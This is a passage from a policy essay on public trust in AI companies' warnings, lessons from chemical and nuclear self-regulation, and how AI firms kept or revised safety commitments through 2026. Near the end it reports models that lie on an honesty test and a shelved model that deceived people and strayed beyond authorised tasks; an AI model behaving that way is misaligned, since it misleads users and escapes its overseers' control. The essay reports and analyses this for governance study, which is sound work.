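| Pew, concern and excitement | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults | Pew Research Center |
| Politico and Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | The Express Tribune |
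| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Labow |

The two polls that asked about motives, by YouGov and Public First, are among the weaker ones. Both firms usually question people who have volunteered for online panels, the method Roser avoided. They weight the answers to match the population, but volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct.

### Experiments on AI warnings

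A poll can show that fearful people also want regulation, but not whether a warning made them fearful. To test that, researchers have to show different messages to randomly chosen groups. Hoes and Gilardi did this in the experiments mentioned earlier, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

The three experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and the researchers registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The researchers found that the headlines about catastrophe didn't distract people from present harms. People were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

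The critics' argument has several steps, and this study tests only one of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes these steps, including the claims that talk of extinction leads politicians to concentrate on future AI and that this takes effort away from current harms. It finds both claims largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, treats the effects on research funding and regulators' priorities as open questions. Newspaper readers can worry about current and future harms at the same time more easily than a small agency can investigate both.

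Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said about AI. To learn whether suspicion of the companies weakens their warnings, researchers would need to give people the same AI warning from speakers who stand to gain different amounts from it, and no published experiment appears to have done this.

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read arguments about the powers of the courts, supposedly from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was quite persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. People seem to consider what would serve a speaker's interests, and to take more notice when he says something else.

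It isn't obvious whether an AI executive who warns about AI is speaking against his own interest. A listener who thinks warnings scare customers away will believe Amodei is, while one who has read about "doom marketing" will hear a sales pitch. Coxon's case is simpler because he had given up shares in Anthropic before he spoke.

### How people judge a company's good deeds

Psychologists call the explanations people give for someone's behaviour attributions. Suppose a bakery gives its unsold bread to a homeless shelter. People who hear about it will probably think the bakery is being kind. If the bakery puts up a large poster about the gift, publicity becomes another possible motive, and most people will think kindness played a smaller part. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this discounting.

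Marketing researchers have applied the idea to companies that support good causes. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), Forehand and Grier found that people don't always think less of a company when they notice that it benefits. They described a company's good works to participants and varied how obvious its own benefit was. They also varied whether the company claimed to be acting purely for the public or admitted that it would gain as well.

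Participants rated the company lowest when it obviously stood to benefit but claimed to be acting only for the public. Admitting the benefit largely prevented these low ratings. Participants evidently minded the apparent deception more than the self-interest, especially if they had thought about the company's reasons before rating it.

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) describes three experiments on companies that people already distrusted. Charitable work improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when they were unsure, and hurt its image when they thought the motives were insincere. People were most suspicious when the cause was closely connected to the company's business, as when a tobacco company pays for cancer research, and when they heard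 about the support from the company itself. A company could avoid this harm by spending more on the cause than on advertising its support.

People attribute a wider range of motives to companies than just selfish and unselfish ones. Ellen, Webb and Mohr's *Building Corporate Associations* (2006) collected people's explanations of why companies support causes and found four kinds: the company was acting from its values, meeting the expectations of customers and others, seeking ordinary commercial success, or exploiting the cause. People responded well to companies they thought were acting from values or seeking ordinary commercial success, and badly to those they thought were exploiting the cause or giving way to pressure from customers and others.

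This fits the CBS poll, in which about half of Americans or more said AI companies seek both power and scientific progress. People can apparently accept that a company is doing something useful without believing its motives are selfless.

### From charity to AI safety promises

These studies suggest that an AI company should admit that safety is good for business, for instance because banks won't buy a model that leaks their customers' data. It should also let outsiders announce the good news, and spend more on safety than on talking about it. By this logic, METR's reports should help Anthropic's reputation more than Anthropic's own essays do, and the computing power OpenAI devoted to monitoring should help OpenAI's reputation more than a launch post about responsibility would.

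A safety promise made at the White House may look like giving way to pressure, which Ellen and colleagues found people dislike in corporate giving. The public may reasonably feel that they learn little about a company when it gives to a children's hospital because customers demanded it. But the comparison with charity is limited, because a safeguard works just as well when a company installs it under public pressure.

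The tobacco example is also imperfect. A cigarette company that pays for cancer research still sells the same cigarettes, whereas an AI company that tests its models is supposed to change the product, so people might be less suspicious of it. They might also be more suspicious, because a donation is complete once it is paid, while most safety promises concern what a company will do in a future emergency that outsiders may never hear about.

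A larger difference is that the researchers mostly asked whether people liked a company or would buy from it. Those questions are separate from whether people believe the company will keep an expensive promise, or want a law to make it do so. Candour can make people like a company more while giving them good reason to doubt that it will keep such a promise. When Anthropic's chief scientist said that his company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead, he was open about a commercial constraint. Someone could respect him for that and still conclude that Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what its rivals do.

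Admitting a motive can also leave the audience worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough and made worse estimates. An AI executive who admits that the company benefits from a claim may likewise sound more honest without being more accurate.

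### Does distrust increase demand for rules?

People who don't trust a company have little reason to rely on its voluntary promises. They can rely more on a law, because someone else checks whether the company obeys it. Distrust might therefore make people less likely to believe an AI company's warnings and more likely to want the government to regulate it. If so, a company with a reputation for hype would fail to convince people that its models are dangerous but would still face more regulation.

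Quinnipiac's September poll is consistent with this but can't establish it. Since 74% of respondents distrusted AI leaders and 86% wanted independent standards, at least 60% did both, which means that at least 81% of those who distrusted the leaders wanted standards. Among the 24% who trusted the leaders, support could have been anywhere from 42% to 100%, so the published totals don't show which group was more likely to want standards. At least 47% of respondents both distrusted the leaders and worried about human survival, so many people must have reasons to worry other than faith in the executives who warn them.

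A Rutgers University survey allows a rough check of whether distrust of AI increases demand for regulation. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If distrust strongly increased demand for regulation, the parties should now be far apart on it, but Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want AI strictly regulated. The slightly higher figure among Democrats is consistent with distrust having some effect, but Democrats tend to favour regulation of most industries anyway. Confidence in AI is also not quite the same as confidence in the companies that make it.

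The best evidence that distrust leads people to want regulation comes from outside AI. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared countries and found more regulation in those where people trusted each other and business less. Citizens of these countries wanted still more regulation, even where they considered the government corrupt. Americans who want AI standards but trust neither party to handle AI resemble these citizens. However, comparisons between countries can't rule out other causes, and heavy regulation may itself reduce trust.

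How suspicion of AI companies affects support for regulation probably depends on which motive people suspect. Those who think a company exaggerates to impress investors may want penalties for misleading claims. Those who think it wants to burden its rivals may oppose the rules it asks for. David Sacks, for example, argued against such rules by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. People who think the danger is invented may see no need for safety rules. These last two beliefs could help the companies that least want regulation.

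An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would show everyone the same warning about an AI model and vary only the speaker: a chief executive about to sell shares, an executive asking for rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford, a university scientist, or an employee who had given up shares to speak. They would ask participants separately how likely the harm is, whether the speaker is exaggerating, whether a voluntary promise would be enough, and whether the law should require outside tests. They would need about 1,600 participants per speaker to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference.

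## When industries regulate themselves and when it lasts

Public distrust gives a company a reason to promise better behaviour, but also makes that promise less useful because fewer people believe it. Companies in other dangerous industries have faced this problem for decades. The chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme seems to have changed little, while the nuclear power industry's appears to have made reactors much safer.

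### Why a company would bind itself

Safety promises cost money to keep, so a company needs a reason to make them when no law requires it. One common reason is to prevent such a law. If legislators think an industry is dealing with a problem, they may turn to other issues, and the industry keeps rules that it wrote and can change.

A company may also want to protect a reputation it shares with its rivals. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that people thought lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

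A good safety record can also attract customers and staff. A company can use a voluntary programme to influence a later law, since legislators often start from what an industry already does, as California's did when they wrote AI companies' safety frameworks into SB 53.

Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives from research on pollution. A company that cuts pollution voluntarily may avoid lawsuits and boycotts, persuade officials to inspect it less often, or encourage stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. Some programmes may pay for themselves, because a factory can pollute less by wasting less material. Lyon discusses this explanation in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*.

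A company's motive for regulating itself affects how long its programme is likely to last. A company has reason to continue a programme that saves it money, whoever is in government. But if it started the programme only to avoid a law, it has little reason to continue once the law passes or nobody is proposing one.

### How a voluntary programme can prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a formal model of companies that regulate themselves to prevent a law. Its main assumption is that political action takes a lot of effort, because people have to learn about the problem, organise, raise money and lobby. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and the public then decides whether a campaign for a law is worth the effort.

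Suppose a law against factory smoke would be worth $8 million to the residents of a town, and a campaign to get it would cost them $5 million. They would campaign, because they would gain $3 million overall. But if the factory first installs filters that are worth $4 million to the residents, the law would add only $4 million more, which is less than the campaign would cost. The residents then don't campaign, and the factory avoids the stricter rule. The residents are also $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won.

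In this theory, a company keeps its opponents out of politics by giving them part of what they want. Economists usually expect a company to keep a competitor out of its market differently, by making entry less profitable, for instance by cutting prices.

The argument works best when the company can't easily reverse its changes. If the factory could remove its filters as soon as the residents stopped organising, the residents would be wise to campaign anyway. An AI company can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon, whereas removing filters takes time and people would notice the smoke.

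To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since people who are already organised can campaign more easily. Companies reduced their releases more where membership was higher. This fits the theory, but customers and employees in those places may also have cared more about pollution, which could have given companies other reasons to clean up.

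### A worked example

A voluntary programme is financially worthwhile for a company if it reduces the expected cost of regulation by more than the programme itself costs. Suppose a law would cost a company $10 million, and a $3 million voluntary programme would lower the chance of the law passing from 60% to 20%. The programme would reduce the company's expected cost from the law from $6 million to $2 million, for a net gain of $1 million after paying for the programme.

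| Situation | Chance of a law without the programme | Chance with it | Expected saving | Result after paying for the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 60% | 20% | $4 million | Gains $1 million |
| The political threat halves | 30% | 10% | $2 million | Loses $1 million |
| The public distrusts the company | 60% | 50% | $1 million | Loses $2 million |

If the political threat halves, perhaps because a new government dislikes regulation, the company should drop the programme even though it works as well as before. If the public distrusts the company, it should never start the programme, because too few people would believe in it to make a law much less likely. A company that loses the public's trust after starting has the same reason to stop, which is one way perceived motives can affect how long self-regulation lasts.

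Distrust can also encourage self-regulation. If people think an industry is reckless, a law becomes more likely, and the industry has more reason to offer a voluntary programme. This would explain Nash's finding that codes appear in distrusted industries. Self-regulation is in the worst position when people are suspicious enough to demand a law and also think any voluntary programme is a trick.

A programme is more likely to survive if the company pays most of the cost at the start. Suppose $2 million of the $3 million goes on building a testing laboratory and $1 million on running it. If the political threat halves after the laboratory is built, continuing costs $1 million and saves $2 million, so the company should carry on.

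Self-regulation is harder to sustain when several companies face the same threat. Suppose five companies would each pay $10 million under the law, and each one that joins the programme reduces the chance of the law by eight percentage points. If all five join, each spends $3 million and lowers its expected cost from the law by $4 million. But a company that leaves saves $3 million and raises its own expected cost by only $0.8 million, so it gains $2.2 million. All five have the same incentive to leave, and if they all do, they end up worse off than if they had all stayed. An industry can prevent this if someone has the power to impose a penalty of more than $2.2 million on any company that leaves.

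### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards, another of the company's plants, in Institute, West Virginia, also had a leak. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership at the end of the decade. By 2000 the industry had adopted versions of the programme in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

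King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the chemical industry's severe reputation problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

Members of Responsible Care agreed to ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

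King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and the kind of product it made, and measured how far the plant was above or below that level.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, but they polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. After joining, they reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The difference in the rate of reduction was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that members did no better than non-members, but weaker evidence that they did worse.

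King and Lenox think the programme attracted companies that wanted to benefit from its reputation without doing the work it required. When every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. After an accident, a careless member can also point to the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice.

Members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their pollution more carefully. They may also have improved in ways that the study didn't measure, such as worker safety. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so non-members were improving too.

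### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced a major redesign of its programme. By then American law covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Most of what members had volunteered to do was now compulsory, so the programme had failed to prevent these rules, although it may have influenced what they required.

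From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors, who visited their headquarters and a sample of their plants. Members had to renew their certification every three years. This seemed to fix the main weakness that King and Lenox had found.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no statistically discernible effect, on average, on emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents, which are rare.

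The likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not require it to meet any particular standard for either. An inspector could confirm that a restaurant has a written cleaning procedure and a manager in charge of it without testing the kitchen for bacteria. Illinois's audits of AI companies may have the same problem, because each company writes most of the framework that auditors will check it against.

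Responsible Care has still lasted for more than three decades. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that over 150 companies took part in 2023. But a programme that lets companies choose their own targets is easy to keep going, so Responsible Care's age is weak evidence that its members would keep an expensive promise.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

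In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the year ended. Every company that ran an American nuclear power plant joined, and all were still members when INPO published its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* in 2007.

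INPO sends teams to inspect every plant. The teams include engineers on loan from other power companies, who know from their own work where problems tend to be. In 2006, companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. INPO gives each plant a written report and a numerical grade, and later checks that managers have fixed the problems.

If they haven't, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to do so, but a suspended company would have had difficulty getting insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads the inspection reports and considers whether they affect a plant's insurability. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributed INPO's success partly to numerical grades, pressure from other companies and insurance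 rates.

Nuclear companies also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the companies' liability for radiation damage, and the blogger Jack Devanney points out that it in effect makes the plants one another's insurers. The title of the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this situation well.

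The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a company or take away its licence. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked a much more public and expensive dispute with the government.

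Despite this support, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. After a review by senior executives, the industry gave INPO more authority.

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

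INPO published these figures about itself, and it wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. The NRC was regulating the same plants, and operators were gaining experience. Because every company joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. The evidence that INPO worked comes from close study of how it operated, which is weaker than a controlled comparison. Still, the improvement was large, and managers had strong reasons to act on INPO's criticism.

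### The cost of INPO's secrecy

INPO doesn't publish its inspection reports. Its officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that publication would make plant staff less candid and encourage companies to aim for the legal minimum. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the NRC still did its own inspections, but that about 12 times in two years it had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

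The public therefore had to trust a system it couldn't see. Government inspectors made this easier because they worked at every plant and had to read INPO's reports. Without them, the secrecy that protected honest discussion could just as easily have hidden a weak programme.

A good private programme can also encourage the government to do less. In 1982 the NRC reduced one type of special inspection because INPO was carrying out similar ones. In March 2026 it made changes that cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC cited decades of better performance, and it still keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. But if INPO's effectiveness depends partly on fear of the NRC, it may decline as the NRC inspects less.

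### What a lasting programme needs

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated it suggested that oil companies create their own version of INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission saw this as a supplement to government oversight.

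The commission also saw why this would be difficult for the oil industry. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, only 26 companies owned American reactors, on 66 sites, while the oil industry had many more companies and used a wider range of technology. Oil executives would also worry about revealing their techniques to competitors. Oil & Gas Journal added that collective action by oil companies raised more antitrust concerns than cooperation among regulated power companies did.

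These cases suggest that self-regulation is most likely to work and to last when someone outside the industry can punish companies for ignoring it. Inspectors need to understand the technology and judge how safely a company operates, since checking paperwork achieved little in the chemical industry. Almost every important company has to take part, and each needs a reason to care about the others' failures. The threat of stricter law also has to outlast news coverage of the original accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, reports a similar argument that a constant threat of more regulation was crucial to sustaining self-regulation in nuclear power.

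These conditions come from a few American industries, and researchers chose to study INPO partly because it was so unusual. The conditions are a reasonable guide to what helps self-regulation succeed, but another industry that meets them could still fail.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Leading AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside punishment | Little under the programme itself | Loss of insurance or an operating licence | Fines or recall in Europe, modest fines in California |
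| Who checks | Companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Companies, evaluators they invite and some government testers |
| What they check | Mostly management procedures | How well and how safely the plant runs | Test results and safeguards, without agreed standards |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak when INPO began | Very strong |
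| Who suffers from one company's accident | The whole industry's reputation | The industry's reputation and its shared insurance | Mostly the industry's reputation |

### How AI companies differ

The AI industry has some of the features that helped INPO. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that they share a reputation that one catastrophe could ruin. Their engineers could inspect one another's work, as nuclear engineers do. But some of the best models with published weights come from Chinese companies, which an American organisation could not easily discipline.

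Competition is a bigger obstacle. In 1979 an American power company rarely lost customers to one in another state, so it could share what it had learned with little risk to its business. An AI company that explains how it made a model safer may also reveal how it made the model more capable. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about its research. Competition law can also discourage AI companies from acting together, as it can with oil companies.

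Inspectors would also find an AI company harder to judge. They can count a reactor's emergency shutdowns or measure toxic emissions from a chimney, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a model's safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have borrowed from nuclear policy, lists the "black box" nature of AI and possibly unclear safety goals among the problems that regulators face. An inspection at launch could come months too late, because the company may already have been using the model internally.

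A nuclear plant needs a licence and insurance to operate, but an American AI company can train and release a model without either. If AI companies had to contribute to a common fund that paid for one another's accidents, each would have a direct reason to want the others inspected. The premiums would be hard to set because insurers have no long record of AI accidents.

AI companies also warn about their own products, while chemical and nuclear companies generally tried to reassure the public. In the worked example, a warning that raised the chance of a law from 30% to 60% would make the voluntary programme worth paying for. But if people decided that the company had exaggerated to impress investors, they might distrust its safety promises too. The programme, which is the company's best means of avoiding a law, would then no longer be worth its cost, even though the warning had made a law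 more likely.

Most of the legal threat to American AI companies now comes from the states. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with a strong federal law, the companies would have less reason to keep any promises they had made in order to avoid regulation.

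## Whether AI companies have kept their safety promises

AI companies have kept many of the safety promises that required little of them, and have weakened or disputed several of the more demanding ones. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also made sacrifices that no law required, such as holding back a new model. Outsiders can confirm only part of this record because most of the promises concern what happens inside the companies.

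### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
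3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
6. publish what their models can and can't do
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to keep these promises until laws on the same subjects took effect. The wording gave them a lot of leeway. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company slightly behind the leaders might never have been bound by it.

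At first, most of the evidence about compliance came from the companies. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports that six of the seven original signatories described their progress in detail, and that Biden officials were pleased. None of the companies used the word "audit". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

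Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked more systematically. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question where this material showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

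The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%.) This is a serious gap because a thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34%. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated material, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of those points automatically.

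A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep the way they protect their model weights secret. The study also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising to.

The companies were most reliable at keeping promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government information that wasn't public.

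### The Seoul commitments and disputes over frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and would say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model, though each company chose its own level.

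Most leading American developers published a safety framework on time. xAI's first version was mostly placeholders, and the company published a fuller one six months late, according to Gallagher. The fuller version limited a model's rate of lying on the MASK honesty test to 50%. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking met the limit, with a rate of 49%.

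OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developer didn't intend) for models with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear.

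The xAI case looks more like a clear breach, because the model exceeded a numerical limit in the company's rule. OpenAI could at least argue about what its wording meant, but nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the model went on sale.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more powerful than today's.

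For an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before releasing a model. The answers in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) include "more than two weeks" and "more than three weeks", which is very little time to examine a model that took months to build.

Other ratings measure openness. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no points for explaining how it acquired its training data, although the company had named broad sources such as public websites and business partners. A company could earn points for openness by fully describing a dangerous practice, so a high score doesn't show that the company is safe. The letter grades assess more than openness but depend on the panel's judgement, and neither kind of rating can reveal a broken promise if the company has kept the breach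 secret.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its process let it verify that safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable levels prior to any model release".

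Two months later OpenAI revised the framework to say that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would make the adjustment only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

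The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards protect people less when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival already sells a model that explains how to make a pathogen, OpenAI loses customers by blocking such requests, and the criminal uses the rival's model instead.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises OpenAI, told Fortune that competitive pressure was governing the company's decisions more than safety was. The clause letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker can also spread weak standards. Suppose a careless company blocks 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more careful than that company, and a third company could then cite OpenAI's 60% to justify 50%. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether its own change meets the condition. Outsiders would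 learn of the change from OpenAI's announcement and would have little evidence to check OpenAI's judgement against.

Anthropic adopted a similar clause before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then admit the risk and press the US government to regulate.

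### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, and to resume only once those measures were adequate. This was the most demanding promise any leading company had made.

The policy did affect what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Those safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to choose between delaying the model and breaking its policy.

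Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness, including regular risk reports.

| | Earlier promise | Later promise |
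|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, changed in April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower | May lower its safeguards, on stated conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without them |
| Anthropic, changed in February 2026 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | Delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that it would help nobody by stopping if less careful companies carried on. Holden Karnofsky's point about the pressure to play down capabilities is a better argument. Defenders of the new version also argued that publishing risks and inviting outside review would do more to bring about good laws than a promise that only one company had made.

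Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else had done so first. It adds that some observers now consider all such commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't keep. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher notes.

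Anthropic can fairly say that it announced the change and had always reserved the right to revise its policy. But a promise about an emergency is useful only if people can rely on it beforehand. If an insurer cancels a policy as a hurricane approaches, it hasn't refused a claim, but the homeowner has still lost the protection they paid for. Anthropic had also benefited from its reputation. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of responsible practices the company was known for.

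The new version is also hard to reconcile with the companies' promise in Seoul not to develop models whose risks they can't keep below their own limits. Anthropic could avoid openly contradicting that promise by changing its limit, since the Seoul text left each company to set its own.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28 that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

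A company that cancels a model nearly ready to sell gives up revenue, which is some evidence that it takes safety seriously. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another accident could have led to lawsuits and new laws, so even a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

People outside OpenAI could see that the model didn't go on sale, but they couldn't rerun the failed tests to check that safety was the real reason. Jain's explanation is more believable than most because it was embarrassing. A company trying to hide weak test scores would be unlikely to choose deception as its excuse. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted weeks.

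### Anthropic's voluntary steps in November 2026

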